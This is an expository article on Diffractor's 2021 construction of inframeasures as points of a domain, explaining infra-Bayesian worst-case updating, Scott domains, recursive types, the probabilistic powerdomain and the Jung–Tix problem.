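# Inframeasures and Domain Theory: Diffractor's Fixpoint Results for Infra-Bayesianism

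## Infra-Bayesianism and the inframeasure

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses do not include the truth. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed it with Alex Appel, who writes on the AI Alignment Forum as Diffractor. Its basic object, the inframeasure, replaces the probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian theory and assigns each prospect its worst-case value over a range of possibilities. In March 2021 Appel showed that one can define inframeasures over the data types of a programming language such as Haskell. Appel also showed that forming the type of inframeasures over a given type is well-behaved enough to be used even in recursive definitions, which define a type in terms of itself.

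The main post, "Inframeasures and Domain Theory", dates from 28 March 2021. Diffractor (2021) published the first part of the proofs the same day in *Infra-Domain proofs 1*, and another post contains the rest. adamShimi, who wrote an explainer of the theory, identifies Diffractor as Appel. Appel had a larger share in this work than in the sequence of posts that founded infra-Bayesianism. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa credit Kosoy with almost all of that sequence's ideas and theorems, and Appel with typing everything up and fleshing out the proof sketches. Under the domain theory post, a contributor commented that virtually all the credit belonged to Appel and that their own part was more or less limited to the proof of Proposition 1, a counterexample of a few lines.

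### Learning without a true hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which spreads weight over a collection of hypotheses, and shifts the weight as observations come in. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over what the learner might observe. In the realizable case, where one of the hypotheses is exactly right, results such as the merging-of-opinions theorem guarantee that the learner's predictions converge to what actually happens. This guarantee is lost in the non-realizable case, where the true environment is not among the hypotheses. Kosoy said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that some guarantees survive if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stationary distribution. She did not think much of this approach, because the physical world reaches such a state only at its heat death.

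A bigger computer would not cure non-realizability for an agent that lives in the world it is learning about, because enlarging the agent also enlarges the world. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are more complex still. Diffractor and Vanessa point to the same gap in Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that considers every computable hypothesis. Running it takes a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and no computable hypothesis describes a world containing such a device.

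Kosoy's solution is to let a hypothesis describe only some features of the world. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. This places no constraint on the odd-numbered bits, so one can represent the hypothesis by the set of all probability distributions in which every even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 1. This set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

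Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't just average over the set and stay Bayesian. She answered that an average always makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits too. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the third bit is 1, and the average values it at 0.5. An agent that trusts this figure will pay 0.4 for one such ticket after another, even if some process too complex for it to model is choosing the bits so that it loses every time. But the set contains distributions on which the third bit is certainly 0, so the ticket's worst-case value is 0, and an agent that uses this value declines to buy it. A ticket that pays 1 if the *fourth* bit is 0 keeps its full value of 1, because every distribution in the set gives that outcome probability 1.

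An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over such sets, and if the real world lies in one of them, the agent can learn this and exploit it. The theory still requires a correct description of the world, but the description can be partial, which makes the requirement much easier to meet. A hypothesis that rules out little gives only a weak guarantee. For example, the set of all distributions is sure to contain the truth, but it guarantees only the lowest possible payoff. These guarantees are lower bounds on expected utility, and an agent that faces no adversary will usually do better than its bound.

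### What Kosoy wants from the theory

nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* places the theory within Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a programme that approaches AI alignment through the mathematics of learning. Part of the aim is to become less confused about what a learning agent is. The more ambitious part is to prove, in some mathematical model, that an AI system will do what its makers want. A proof that assumed realizability would not apply to any agent in the real world, which is why Kosoy took up this problem.

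Non-realizability also explains the interest in reflection, where agents reason about themselves. An agent cannot have a perfect model of itself, because if it is told what it will do, it may do the opposite. A similar problem arises when an agent faces someone who can predict it. If the agent could also predict the predictor, the same paradox would arise. In the interview, Kosoy treats both as special cases of non-realizability.

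The best-known puzzle of this kind is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take only box A or both boxes A and B. Box B holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in box A if it foresaw that the agent would take only A, and otherwise left it empty. Diffractor and Vanessa handle such problems with the Nirvana trick. The agent considers one environment for each possible prediction and receives infinite reward ("Nirvana") in any environment whose prediction it contradicts. If it takes only A, its worst case is $1,000,000, in the environment where the predictor foresaw this, because the other environment gives infinite reward. If it takes both boxes, its worst case is $1,000, again in the environment with the correct prediction. An agent that maximises its worst case therefore takes only A. In this form, the trick works only for agents that do not randomise.

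The sequence's page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, also lists multi-agent theory, embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they act in) and reflection as applications, but describes them as more speculative.

### From expectations to worst cases

A probability distribution μ over a space X of outcomes gives every payoff function f an expectation, ∫f dμ. One can also start from the other end and take the rule that sends payoff functions to numbers as the basic thing. Mathematicians call such a rule a functional. The functionals that come from probability distributions have these properties:

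- They are monotone: if f pays at least as much as g in every outcome, f gets at least as high a value.
- They are linear: the value of a sum is the sum of the values, and doubling the payoffs doubles the value.
- They send the constant payoff 1 to the number 1.

Conversely, leaving technicalities aside, any functional with these properties comes from a probability distribution. For a coin, let p be the value that the functional gives to a ticket paying 1 on heads. A ticket paying 1 on tails must then have the value 1 − p, since the two tickets together pay 1 for certain. Monotonicity keeps both values from being negative, so they form a probability distribution over the two outcomes. Without the requirement about the constant 1, the same reasoning gives measures, whose total mass can be any non-negative number.

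The next step adds a constant. An a-measure (short for "affine measure") is a pair (m, b) of a measure m and a number b of at least 0. It gives f the value

∫f dm + b.

The number b is a payoff that the agent gets whatever f may be. An inframeasure is a set Ψ of a-measures, which an agent judges by its worst member:

ψ(f) = inf { ∫f dm + b : (m, b) ∈ Ψ }.

Here "inf" stands for the infimum, the largest number that is less than or equal to every value. In most small examples it is the minimum.

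Suppose a coin's chance of heads, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and the agent knows nothing more about it. Every a-measure in the set is an ordinary probability distribution with b = 0. A prize of 10 on heads has the expectation 10p, which is lowest at p = 0.4, so the prize is worth 4. The same prize on tails has the expectation 10(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, so it is worth 3. An agent that holds both prizes gets 10 however the coin lands, so the pair is worth 10, more than the sum of its parts. ψ is therefore not additive, because no single value of p minimizes both expectations. A Bayesian who settled on p = 0.55 would value the prizes at 5.5 and 4.5, which do add up to 10, but either figure could be too high.

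What remains of linearity is a weaker property, concavity. A mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least as much as the same mixture of their values. Half of each prize pays 5 for certain and is worth 5, while the average of 4 and 3 is 3.5. In general an inframeasure's functional ψ satisfies four conditions:

- It is monotone.
- It is concave: ψ(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ pψ(f) + (1 − p)ψ(g) for every p between 0 and 1.
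- It is Lipschitz: there is a fixed number λ such that, if f and g never differ by more than d, then ψ(f) and ψ(g) do not differ by more than λd.
- It sends the constant payoff 0 to a number of at least 0.

All four properties come from the a-measures. A minimum of affine functions is concave, b is never negative, and bounding the mass of the measures limits how fast ψ can change. For the coin, λ is 1 because every measure in the set has mass 1.

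Different sets can produce the same ψ. For the coin, the two distributions with p = 0.4 and p = 0.7 give every payoff function the same value as the whole interval, because the worst case always lies at one of the ends. Kosoy and Appel treat such sets as one inframeasure and represent it by the largest of them. As a result, ψ and the largest set are interchangeable over Polish spaces, the usual setting for probability theory, which have a notion of distance and enough limit points. If the space is not compact, ψ must also meet a technical condition. Appel could prove only later that the two are interchangeable for the types of a programming language.

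An infradistribution is an inframeasure with ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1. The coin is an example of the simplest kind, a crisp infradistribution, which is given by a closed convex set of ordinary probability distributions. Researchers in imprecise probability have long worked with crisp infradistributions, which they call credal sets. Kosoy and Appel's main addition was the number b, which they needed for updating.

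### Why an update needs b

Suppose a machine issues a ticket, which may be blank, red or green. If the ticket is blank, the agent receives 1. If it is not blank, the agent learns this and has to guess the colour, receiving 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent considers two distributions possible, L and H, and has no weights for them. Under L, the ticket is red with probability 0.2 and otherwise blank. Under H, it is green with probability 0.6 and otherwise blank.

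Before the machine starts, the agent can compare plans. Guessing red has an expected payoff of 1 on L (0.8 from blank tickets and 0.2 from correct guesses) and 0.4 on H. Guessing green has an expected payoff of 0.8 on L and 1 on H. The worst case is 0.4 for red and 0.8 for green, so the agent should plan to guess green.

Now the machine issues a ticket that is not blank, and the agent updates in the obvious way, by conditioning each distribution on this fact. L then makes red certain, and H makes green certain. Each guess has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer green. The update has discarded the fact that a coloured ticket was three times as likely on H as on L. A Bayesian would have used this fact to shift weight towards H, but the agent cannot, because a bare set of distributions has no weights.

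It helps to leave the measures at their reduced size, with mass 0.2 on red for L and mass 0.6 on green for H, but that is not enough. Guessing red is now worth 0.2 on L and 0 on H, guessing green 0 on L and 0.6 on H, and both worst cases are still 0. What is missing is the payoff from blank tickets. On L it contributed 0.8 to the plan, on H 0.4. If the agent keeps these amounts as b, its two a-measures are mass 0.2 with b = 0.8 and mass 0.6 with b = 0.4, and the original comparison comes back:

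| Guess | Value on L | Value on H | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Green | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | 0.8 |

The updated agent prefers what it would have chosen in advance, which decision theorists call dynamic consistency. The last step restores the normal scale. A payoff of 0 on every coloured ticket is now worth 0.4, and a payoff of 1 on all of them is worth 1. Subtracting 0.4 and dividing by 0.6 changes these values to 0 and 1 without changing the ranking. Red is then worth 0 and green two thirds.

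Diffractor and Vanessa make the same point with a fair coin that the agent sees before it says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, while on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". On tails, the agent should say "tails". On heads, the two answers look equally good to an agent that has forgotten the tails branch. But that branch adds 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included, the worst-case expected reward is 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0.5 for saying "tails".

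An agent could avoid all this by fixing its whole policy at the start and never updating, and Kosoy grants in the AXRP interview that crisp sets are good enough for that. If the agent does update, its new inframeasure depends, oddly, on the payoffs in situations that did not occur. Had blank tickets paid nothing, both values of b would have been 0, and the agent would have been indifferent between red and green both before and after the draw. This dependence never shows in ordinary Bayesian updating, because with a single distribution the payoff from situations that did not occur adds the same amount to every option. An inframeasure therefore reflects some of the agent's interests as well as its beliefs about the world.

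### From coins to computations

A computation may be unfinished, unlike a coin toss, a ticket or a string of bits, which is settled even when nobody knows it. It may have printed six digits and still be working on the seventh, or it may run forever without printing any. An agent that reasons about programs, or about other agents that are programs, has to be uncertain about such objects, and they do not form a Polish space. The question was whether an agent can hold worst-case uncertainty over computations in the same way as over a coin toss. Appel, who wrote the 2021 posts, reported knowing no Haskell but a fair amount of domain theory, the branch of mathematics that treats data types as spaces of partial information, and used it as a stand-in for an actual implementation.

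## Domains, recursive definitions and the difficulty with probability

Domain theory grew out of Dana Scott's work around 1970 on what programs mean. It orders the possible results of a computation, complete and incomplete, by how much information they contain. Appel's main example is the type of infinite bitstrings, which must also contain every finite string, because a finite string is the output so far of a computation that is still running.

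### What makes an ordered set a domain

The strings form a tree. The empty string is the root, 0 and 1 sit above it, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the infinite strings lie at the ends of the branches. A string x is below y, written x ⊑ y, if y begins with x. So 01 ⊑ 0110, while 0 and 1 are incomparable, since neither begins with the other. Definitions of a domain vary, and Appel's has three conditions.

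The first is a least point, called bottom and written ⊥. In the tree, ⊥ is the empty string, and it also stands for a program that runs forever without printing anything.

The second is that every directed set has a supremum. A set is directed if any two of its points have an upper bound inside the set, as in the chain 0, 01, 010, 0101 and so on. The supremum of this chain is the infinite string 0101…, which contains all the information in the chain and no more. A tree of only finite strings doesn't meet this condition, because it lacks the infinite string.

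The third condition, continuity, requires every point to be the supremum of the points that approximate it. A point x approximates y, written x ≪ y, if every directed set whose supremum is at or above y already contains a point at or above x. The string 01 approximates the infinite string 0101…, because any directed set with that supremum must contain a string that begins with 01. The infinite string does not approximate itself, because the set of its finite beginnings has it as supremum but does not contain it. It still meets the condition, since each of those finite beginnings approximates it.

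One ordered set that fails consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ∞ on top, plus a point a that lies above 0 and below ∞ but is incomparable with all the numbers in between. The supremum of the numbers is ∞, which is above a, but no single number is above a, so a does not approximate itself. Only 0 approximates a, and the supremum of 0 alone is 0, so a cannot be recovered from the elements that approximate it.

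Functions between domains should be Scott-continuous, which means that more informative inputs give outputs at least as informative and that the function preserves suprema of directed sets. Flipping every digit is Scott-continuous. A function that returns "yes" on the infinite string 000… and ⊥ on everything else preserves the order but not suprema, since it returns ⊥ on each of 0, 00, 000, … and "yes" on their supremum. No program can compute this function, because it would have to read infinitely many digits before returning "yes".

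### Fixpoints of functions

Suppose a program defines a bitstring s by s = F(s), where F(s) is a 0 followed by s with all its digits flipped. The program's result should then be a fixpoint of F. We can find it by starting with no information about s, written ⊥, and applying F repeatedly: F(⊥) = 0, F(0) = 01, F(01) = 010, F(010) = 0101. The supremum of these strings is the infinite string 0101…, which F leaves unchanged.

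This works for any Scott-continuous F from a domain to itself. Since ⊥ is below everything, ⊥ ⊑ F(⊥). Applying F to both sides gives F(⊥) ⊑ F(F(⊥)), and so on, so the points Fⁿ(⊥) form a chain and have a supremum. Continuity then allows F to move inside the supremum:

F(⊔ Fⁿ(⊥)) = ⊔ Fⁿ⁺¹(⊥) = ⊔ Fⁿ(⊥).

The last step only drops ⊥ from the start of the chain, which does not change the supremum. Any other fixpoint y lies above ⊥, hence above F(⊥), and hence above every Fⁿ(⊥), so the fixpoint found this way is the least.

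Preserving the order would not be enough. For example, take the numbers 0, 1, 2, … followed by ∞ and then ∞ + 1, and let F add 1 to everything except the top element, which it leaves unchanged. Applying F repeatedly from 0 gives a chain whose supremum is ∞, but F maps ∞ to ∞ + 1, so the supremum is not a fixpoint.

A least fixpoint can also be uninformative. If a program defines s as s, then F is the identity, every string is a fixpoint, and the least of them is ⊥. This is correct because such a program calls itself forever.

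### Types defined in terms of themselves

The unknown in a recursive type equation is a domain. Appel's first example is D ≅ D + D, where ≅ means that both sides of the equation have the same structure. The sum D + D consists of two separate copies of D with a new bottom element below both.

The construction starts with a single point. Substituting it for D on the right gives two points with a new bottom below them, which is the type of truth values. Substituting this type for D gives a tree with seven points, four of them leaves, and the next stage has fifteen points, eight of them leaves. Stage n consists of all strings with fewer than n digits.

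Each stage is included in the next, and a map back cuts strings down to the length that the earlier stage allows. Including a string in the next stage and then cutting it back leaves it unchanged, but cutting it back first may remove a digit that inclusion does not restore. A point of the limit is a sequence of strings, one from each stage, in which cutting back any string after the first gives the one before it. Sequences that stop growing describe finite strings, and the rest describe infinite strings, which occur in no stage. Together these strings form the infinite tree. Placing two copies of this tree above a new root gives the same tree again, where the first digit of a string determines which copy it is in. Domain theorists call this limit the bilimit, because the inclusions and the maps back lead to the same object.

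The same recipe solves D ≅ T(D) for other type constructors T, if T meets two requirements. First, T must be locally continuous, meaning that it turns each function from D to E into one from T(D) to T(E) and preserves suprema of directed sets of functions. On the bilimit D, let cₙ be the function that maps each point to its approximation at stage n. These functions increase with n, and their supremum is the identity. If T is locally continuous, the supremum of the functions T(cₙ) is the identity on T(D), so T(D) is the bilimit of the stages T(D₁), T(D₂), … These are the original stages without the first, and omitting it doesn't change the bilimit, so T(D) ≅ D. Without local continuity, T(D) could contain points that the stages don't approximate.

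Second, every stage has to be a domain of the right kind, which is difficult to ensure once equations contain function types. In D ≅ [D → D]⊥, the brackets stand for the Scott-continuous functions from D to itself, and the subscript adds a new bottom. The solution is a model of the lazy lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which every value is a function. But the functions between two domains do not always form a domain, because the function space itself may not be continuous. The equation therefore has to be solved in a category of domains that is Cartesian closed, which here means that it contains the one-point domain and the products and function spaces of its members. Chen, Kou and Lyu (2026), in *Finite-valuation approximable structures*, recall that there are two largest such categories, the FS-domains and the L-domains.

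### Why probability distributions fit badly

On a domain, the natural events are those that a finite amount of output can confirm, such as "the string begins with 01". They correspond to the Scott-open sets. Such a set contains everything above its members, and any directed set whose supremum lies in it has a member in it already. A continuous valuation μ assigns a probability to each Scott-open set and satisfies

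μ(U) + μ(V) = μ(U ∪ V) + μ(U ∩ V),

along with a continuity condition. One valuation is below another if it gives no Scott-open set a higher probability. With this order, the valuations on D form its probabilistic powerdomain, which Claire Jones and Gordon Plotkin introduced in 1989. The functional view of the previous section carries over too. As Goubault-Larrecq and Jia (2022), in *Continuous R-valuations*, note, continuous valuations correspond exactly to linear Scott-continuous functionals on non-negative payoff functions.

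Jones proved that the valuations on a domain form a domain, and Chen and colleagues give a short proof of local continuity. What goes wrong is that the powerdomain destroys the lattice structure, meaning the least upper bounds on which the best-behaved categories rely. A small example is enough to see it. Two programs run side by side, and each either finishes or does not. There are four outcomes (neither finishes, only the first, only the second, both), and any two of them have a least upper bound. Now compare four distributions over them:

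| Distribution | First finishes | Second finishes | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁: the first finishes half the time, the second never | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| μ₂: the second finishes half the time, the first never | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| ν₁: a fair coin picks the one that finishes | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| ν₂: a fair coin decides between both and neither | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Both ν₁ and ν₂ are upper bounds of μ₁ and μ₂. A least upper bound would have to lie below ν₁ and ν₂, so it would give "at least one" probability at most ½ and "both" probability 0. The first two columns always have the same sum as the last two, so the first two would also sum to at most ½. But any upper bound of μ₁ and μ₂ has at least ½ in each of the first two columns, for a sum of at least 1, so no least upper bound exists.

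Knowing that each program finishes at least half the time does not tell us how the two are correlated, but a single distribution has to specify the correlation. The set of all distributions with at least ½ in both columns expresses exactly what we know, which is the reason to hope that inframeasures will do better.

### The Jung–Tix problem

The example rules out BC-domains, in which every set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Jean Goubault-Larrecq (2012), in *QRB-Domains and the Probabilistic Powerdomain*, pointed out that L-domains also fail, which left only the FS-domains and a smaller class, the RB-domains, as candidates. In both classes, the identity function is the limit of an increasing family of functions that each meet a finiteness condition. For an FS-domain, each function q in the family must have a finite set M such that, for every point x, some m in M satisfies q(x)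 ⊑ m ⊑ x. In the tree of bitstrings, for example, q can cut strings after n digits, and M is then the set of strings with at most n digits. For an RB-domain, each q must take only finitely many values.

Achim Jung and Regina Tix asked in 1998 whether any Cartesian closed category of continuous domains is closed under the probabilistic powerdomain. They could handle finite trees and finite upside-down trees, but not finite ordered sets in general. Goubault-Larrecq saw no progress in the fourteen years after that, and his own candidate, a class of domains with a weaker form of continuity, turned out not to be Cartesian closed. *Domains and Stochastic Processes* (2018) added the case of complete chains, but the general question was still open when Appel wrote about it in 2021.

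Researchers have found ways to give meaning to probabilistic programs without answering this question. In *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages*, Goubault-Larrecq, Jia and Théron (2021) drop the requirement that domains be continuous and work with all ordered sets that have suprema of directed sets. This category is Cartesian closed and closed under valuations, but one can no longer prove in the usual way that two independent random draws can be swapped. To recover this result, they keep only the valuations that arise as repeated suprema of very simple ones. Quasi-Borel predomains, which Matthijs Vákár, Ohad Kammar and Sam Staton introduced in 2019, leave the standard setting altogether. They combine an information order with a separate account of which functions count as random elements of a type, and they support function types, recursion and continuous distributions.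 Appel mentions another approach, through a generalisation of domains called QCB spaces, and remarks that one has to go rather far afield.

In July 2026, *FS≠RB* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2026) reported two results by Yuxu Chen, Hui Kou and Zhenchao Lyu. They had shown that FS-domains and RB-domains are different, settling a question open since 1990. They had also shown that the powerdomain of an RB-domain need not be an RB-domain, and the four outcomes above are already a counterexample. In August, Chen and colleagues answered yes to Jung and Tix's question. Their category, ωFVA, consists of the domains whose identity function is the supremum of an increasing sequence of functions, each of which passes through the valuations on some finite ordered set. It is Cartesian closed, closed under valuations, and contains every BC-domain with a countable basis. If the identity on a domain is the supremum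 of functions passing through members of ωFVA, the domain is also a member. The functions cₙ on a bilimit pass through the stages in this way, so recursive equations built from products, function spaces and valuations have solutions in ωFVA.

Chen and colleagues left open whether the FS-domains as a whole are closed under valuations. In October, Xi, Shen and Zhao (2026) proved in *Probabilistic Powerdomains of Pointed FS-Domains Are FS-Domains* that the valuations on any FS-domain with a bottom form an FS-domain. Their proof sorts the points of the domain into finitely many classes and picks an anchor point for each. To approximate a valuation, it moves the mass downwards and shrinks it by factors that depend on how much mass lies in and above each class. This alone would not preserve the order, because mass that moves up to another class may shrink more than before. Xi and colleagues therefore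 place a little extra mass on the anchors, and this extra mass grows by enough to cover the loss.

One of Appel's arguments for inframeasures was that ordinary probability did not fit into any of the familiar categories of domains. This argument is weaker now, because probability does fit into the category of FS-domains with a bottom. But this class is much larger than that of the BC-domains, and the example of the two programs still shows that some least upper bounds are lost with distributions but preserved with sets of distributions.

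### Probability mixed with unresolved choice

Domain theorists had worked with sets of distributions for about two decades before Appel's posts. They used them to model programs that toss coins and also leave some choices to a scheduler or an opponent. In *Semantic Domains for Combining Probability and Non-Determinism* (2009), Tix, Keimel and Plotkin model such programs by convex sets of valuations. In the version they call demonic, the opponent is hostile and a smaller set counts as more informative, as with inframeasures.

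Goubault-Larrecq's *Continuous Previsions* (2007) treats the same subject using functionals. A prevision is a Scott-continuous functional F on non-negative payoff functions that satisfies F(af) = aF(f) for every number a ≥ 0. It is superlinear if F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g), and normalised if F(f + c) = F(f) + c for every constant c ≥ 0.

A superlinear, normalised prevision is the same thing as a crisp infradistribution. Appel's condition for crispness, ψ(af + c) = aψ(f) + c, combines the first and third of these properties. Given the first, superlinearity is equivalent to concavity, because F(f + g) = 2F(½f + ½g). The Lipschitz condition also follows, because if f exceeds g by at most d, then F(f) ≤ F(g + d) = F(g) + d. The remaining difference is that Appel also allows negative payoffs. F can be extended to any f that never falls below −n by adding n to f, applying F and subtracting n, and normalisation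 ensures that the result does not depend on the choice of n.

Inframeasures need not be previsions, because a guaranteed payoff b breaks the rule F(af) = aF(f), which every prevision obeys. In the previous section's ticket machine example, a prize of 1 for guessing green correctly was worth two thirds after the update and rescaling. A prize of 2 is still worth two thirds, because the worst case is L, where no ticket is green. A prize of ½ is worth ½, because the worst case is then H.

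For crisp infradistributions, much of what Appel needed was available by 2008. In *Prevision Domains and Convex Powercones*, Goubault-Larrecq showed that previsions and convex sets of valuations are equivalent over every coherent domain, and that they form continuous ordered sets. Coherence means that compact upward-closed sets have compact intersections, and BC-domains have this property. A short argument then shows that any family of convex compact sets with an upper bound has a least one. The upper bound is a non-empty set contained in every member of the family, so the intersection of the family is not empty. The intersection is also convex, and it is compact because valuations on a coherent domain form a coherent domain, so it is the least upper bound.

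Keimel and Plotkin's *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism* (2017) allows the total mass to be less than 1, with the missing part representing computations that never finish. They characterise the mixed powerdomains by algebraic laws, mainly that probabilistic choice distributes over unresolved choice. Their functionals also double when the payoffs double, so they have no b term either.

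Goubault-Larrecq used demonic (hostile) choice to get around the Jung–Tix problem. As Chen and colleagues describe it, his 2019 programming language separates value types, which contain probabilistic choice, from computation types, and moving from the first to the second introduces demonic choice. Only the value types have to be closed under valuations, and only the computation types under function spaces. Appel planned to use a single category for both purposes, with worst-case uncertainty in place of plain probability.

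### A domain of credal sets

The closest recent work is *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* by Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026). It orders the non-empty compact sets of probability distributions over a compact metric space by reverse inclusion, so the sets containing a single distribution are maximal. The convex sets in this order are Appel's crisp infradistributions over the same space.

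Much of the paper concerns conditioning, which has no counterpart in Appel's construction. An event may be incomplete. It consists of two disjoint open sets, one of outcomes definitely inside the event and one of outcomes definitely outside, and its probability is an interval. Edalat and colleagues give rules of inference for conditional probability and Bayesian updating, prove them sound and complete, and extend the theory to conditional independence. In one of their examples, between 1% and 5% of people have a disease. A test detects it in 85% to 95% of cases and correctly clears 90% to 99% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease lies between 7.9% and 83.3%. Using the midpoints of all three ranges would give 33.6%, with no indication of this spread.

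Their update conditions every distribution in the set separately, so it has the defect that led Kosoy and Appel to introduce b. In the ticket machine example, it would give the agent no reason to prefer green.

The other large difference is the underlying space. Edalat and colleagues also define events and conditional probability for single distributions on domains, but for credal sets they require a compact metric space. A type of unfinished computations is not such a space, because no point in a metric space lies below another in the way that 01 lies below 0110. They also do not treat the step from a space to its credal sets as a type constructor, which is necessary for using it in an equation such as D ≅ T(D).

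## Making inframeasures the points of a domain

Appel wanted to build a domain whose points are the inframeasures over a space X, which might be a type of unfinished computations. The inframeasures are ordered by information, with ψ ⊑ φ if ψ(f) ≤ φ(f) for every payoff function f. A smaller set of a-measures contains fewer bad cases, so it gives higher values and is higher in the order. Appel first builds a large domain of functionals and then shows that the inframeasures inside it inherit its structure.

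### Which payoff functions have an expectation

Over a Polish space, inframeasures assign values to bounded continuous payoff functions. Domain theory uses Scott-continuous functions instead. A numerical function f is continuous in this sense if, for every number q, the points where f exceeds q form an open set. Such functions, which analysts call lower-semicontinuous, can drop in value at a single point but not jump up there. For example, on the type of bitstrings, the payoff function that is 1 if a 1 is ever printed and 0 otherwise is lower-semicontinuous. If the two values are swapped, it no longer is, because no finite output rules out a later 1.

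Proposition 1 shows that inframeasures can't be extended to more functions in the obvious way, by taking limits. Limits work for a single probability distribution because of the dominated convergence theorem, which says that if uniformly bounded functions converge at every point, their expectations converge to the expectation of the limit. For a counterexample, let Ψ be the set of all probability distributions on the interval [0,1], so that ψ(f) is the minimum of f. Let fₙ be 1 everywhere except for a V-shaped dip between 0 and 2·2⁻ⁿ, which reaches 0 at 2⁻ⁿ. Every point is outside the dip from some n onwards, so the functions converge to the constant function 1. But ψ(fₙ) is 0 for every n, so the values don't converge to ψ(1), which is 1.

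By Theorem 1, ψ does preserve limits of increasing sequences. If functions fₙ with a common lower bound increase to f, then ψ(fₙ) converges to ψ(f). Diffractor proves this using sets of a-measures. Since ψ(fₙ) never exceeds ψ(f), it is enough to show that the limit is at least ψ(f). For each n, let (mₙ, bₙ) be an a-measure in Ψ that comes close to the worst case for fₙ. If the numbers bₙ go to infinity, so do the values ψ(fₙ), because the masses are bounded. Otherwise some subsequence converges to an a-measure (m, b) in Ψ. For any fixed j, fₙ ≥ fⱼ for all later n, so the limit of the values is at least ∫fⱼ dm + b. Since this holds for every j, the ordinary monotone convergence theorem implies that the limit is at least ∫f dm + b, which is at least ψ(f).

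The dips show where this argument needs an increasing sequence. The worst case for fₙ is the point mass at 2⁻ⁿ. These distributions converge to the point mass at 0, where none of the functions dips.

On a metric space, every lower-semicontinuous f with a lower bound is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous functions, such as fₙ(x) = min(n, inf_y (f(y) + n·d(x, y))), where d is the distance. Theorem 1 therefore determines ψ(f). Taking increasing limits again adds no new functions, because increasing limits of lower-semicontinuous functions are also lower-semicontinuous. So inframeasures can assign values to exactly the functions that domain theory requires, provided these have a lower bound. By Theorem 1, ψ also preserves suprema of increasing sequences. Over a Polish space, these sequences can replace directed sets, so ψ is Scott-continuous.

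An inframeasure is then a point of

X → (−∞,∞ → [−∞,∞]].

The inner brackets contain the payoff functions and the outer brackets the functionals on them. Both are Scott-continuous and ordered pointwise. Payoffs may be ∞, because directed sets need suprema, but not −∞, because Theorem 1 requires a lower bound. The functionals' values include −∞ so that the space of functionals has a bottom element, although no inframeasure takes this value. Appel also develops a parallel version in which both the payoffs and the functionals' values lie in [0,1].

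### Which spaces qualify

Appel next chose to work with the ω-BC domains, a category of L-domains. The L-domains looked more promising than the FS-domains because a function space gets its lattice structure from its outputs, and the outputs here are numbers, which form a complete lattice. The ω-BC domains also have a countable basis, which suits a computer because it can handle only finite strings. Complete lattices have even more structure, but a sum type D + E is never one, since its two halves have no common upper bound.

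By Theorem 2, [X → [0,1]] is an ω-BC domain if X is second-countable and locally compact. Second-countable means that countably many basic open sets generate all the others. Locally compact means that whenever a point x lies in an open set O, there are an open set U and a compact set K with x ∈ U ⊆ K ⊆ O.

The proof builds each payoff function f out of steps (U↘q), which equal a rational number q on a basic open set U and 0 elsewhere. If q < f(x), local compactness provides such a U around x, inside a compact set K on which f exceeds q. This step approximates f, meaning that any directed set of functions whose supremum is at least f contains a function above (U↘q). At each point of K, some function in the directed set exceeds q there and nearby. Since K is compact, finitely many of these functions are enough for at least one to exceed q at each point of K. The directed set contains an upper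 bound of them, which lies above (U↘q). Since q can be arbitrarily close to f(x) at every x, f is the supremum of these steps.

The assumption of local compactness is hard to drop. Farjudian and Jung (2024) point out in *Continuous Domains for Function Spaces Using Spectral Compactification* that [X → D] is not a continuous domain if X is not core-compact and D is a bounded-complete domain with more than one point. Core-compactness is slightly weaker than local compactness, but various infinite-dimensional spaces from functional analysis lack even that. Inframeasures exist over the Polish spaces among these, but Appel's method does not turn those inframeasures into a domain.

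Since [X → [0,1]] is second-countable and locally compact, applying Theorem 2 again gives the domain of functionals. For payoffs in (−∞,∞], X must also be compact so that every Scott-continuous payoff function has a lower bound. Every domain is compact, because any open set containing ⊥ is the whole domain, but this condition excludes Polish spaces that aren't compact.

### How a subset inherits the structure

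Most functionals in this large domain are not inframeasures. Theorem 3, the Retraction Theorem, gives conditions under which a subset of a domain is itself a domain. Let D be an ω-BC domain with a top element, and let P be a non-empty subset of D that contains the suprema of its directed subsets and the infima of its non-empty subsets. Then P is also an ω-BC domain.

Suppose first that P contains the top. Map each point x of D to r(x), the infimum of all points of P above x. This is the least point of P above x, so r fixes every point of P. To see that r is Scott-continuous, let A be a directed set and let s be the supremum of the points r(x) for x in A. Then s lies in P and is above every x in A, hence above ⊔A, so r(⊔A) ⊑ s. The reverse inequality holds because r preserves the order. Since r is continuous and fixes every point of P, it sends a basis of D to a basis of P. If P lacks the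 top, one can add it, apply the argument and remove it again.

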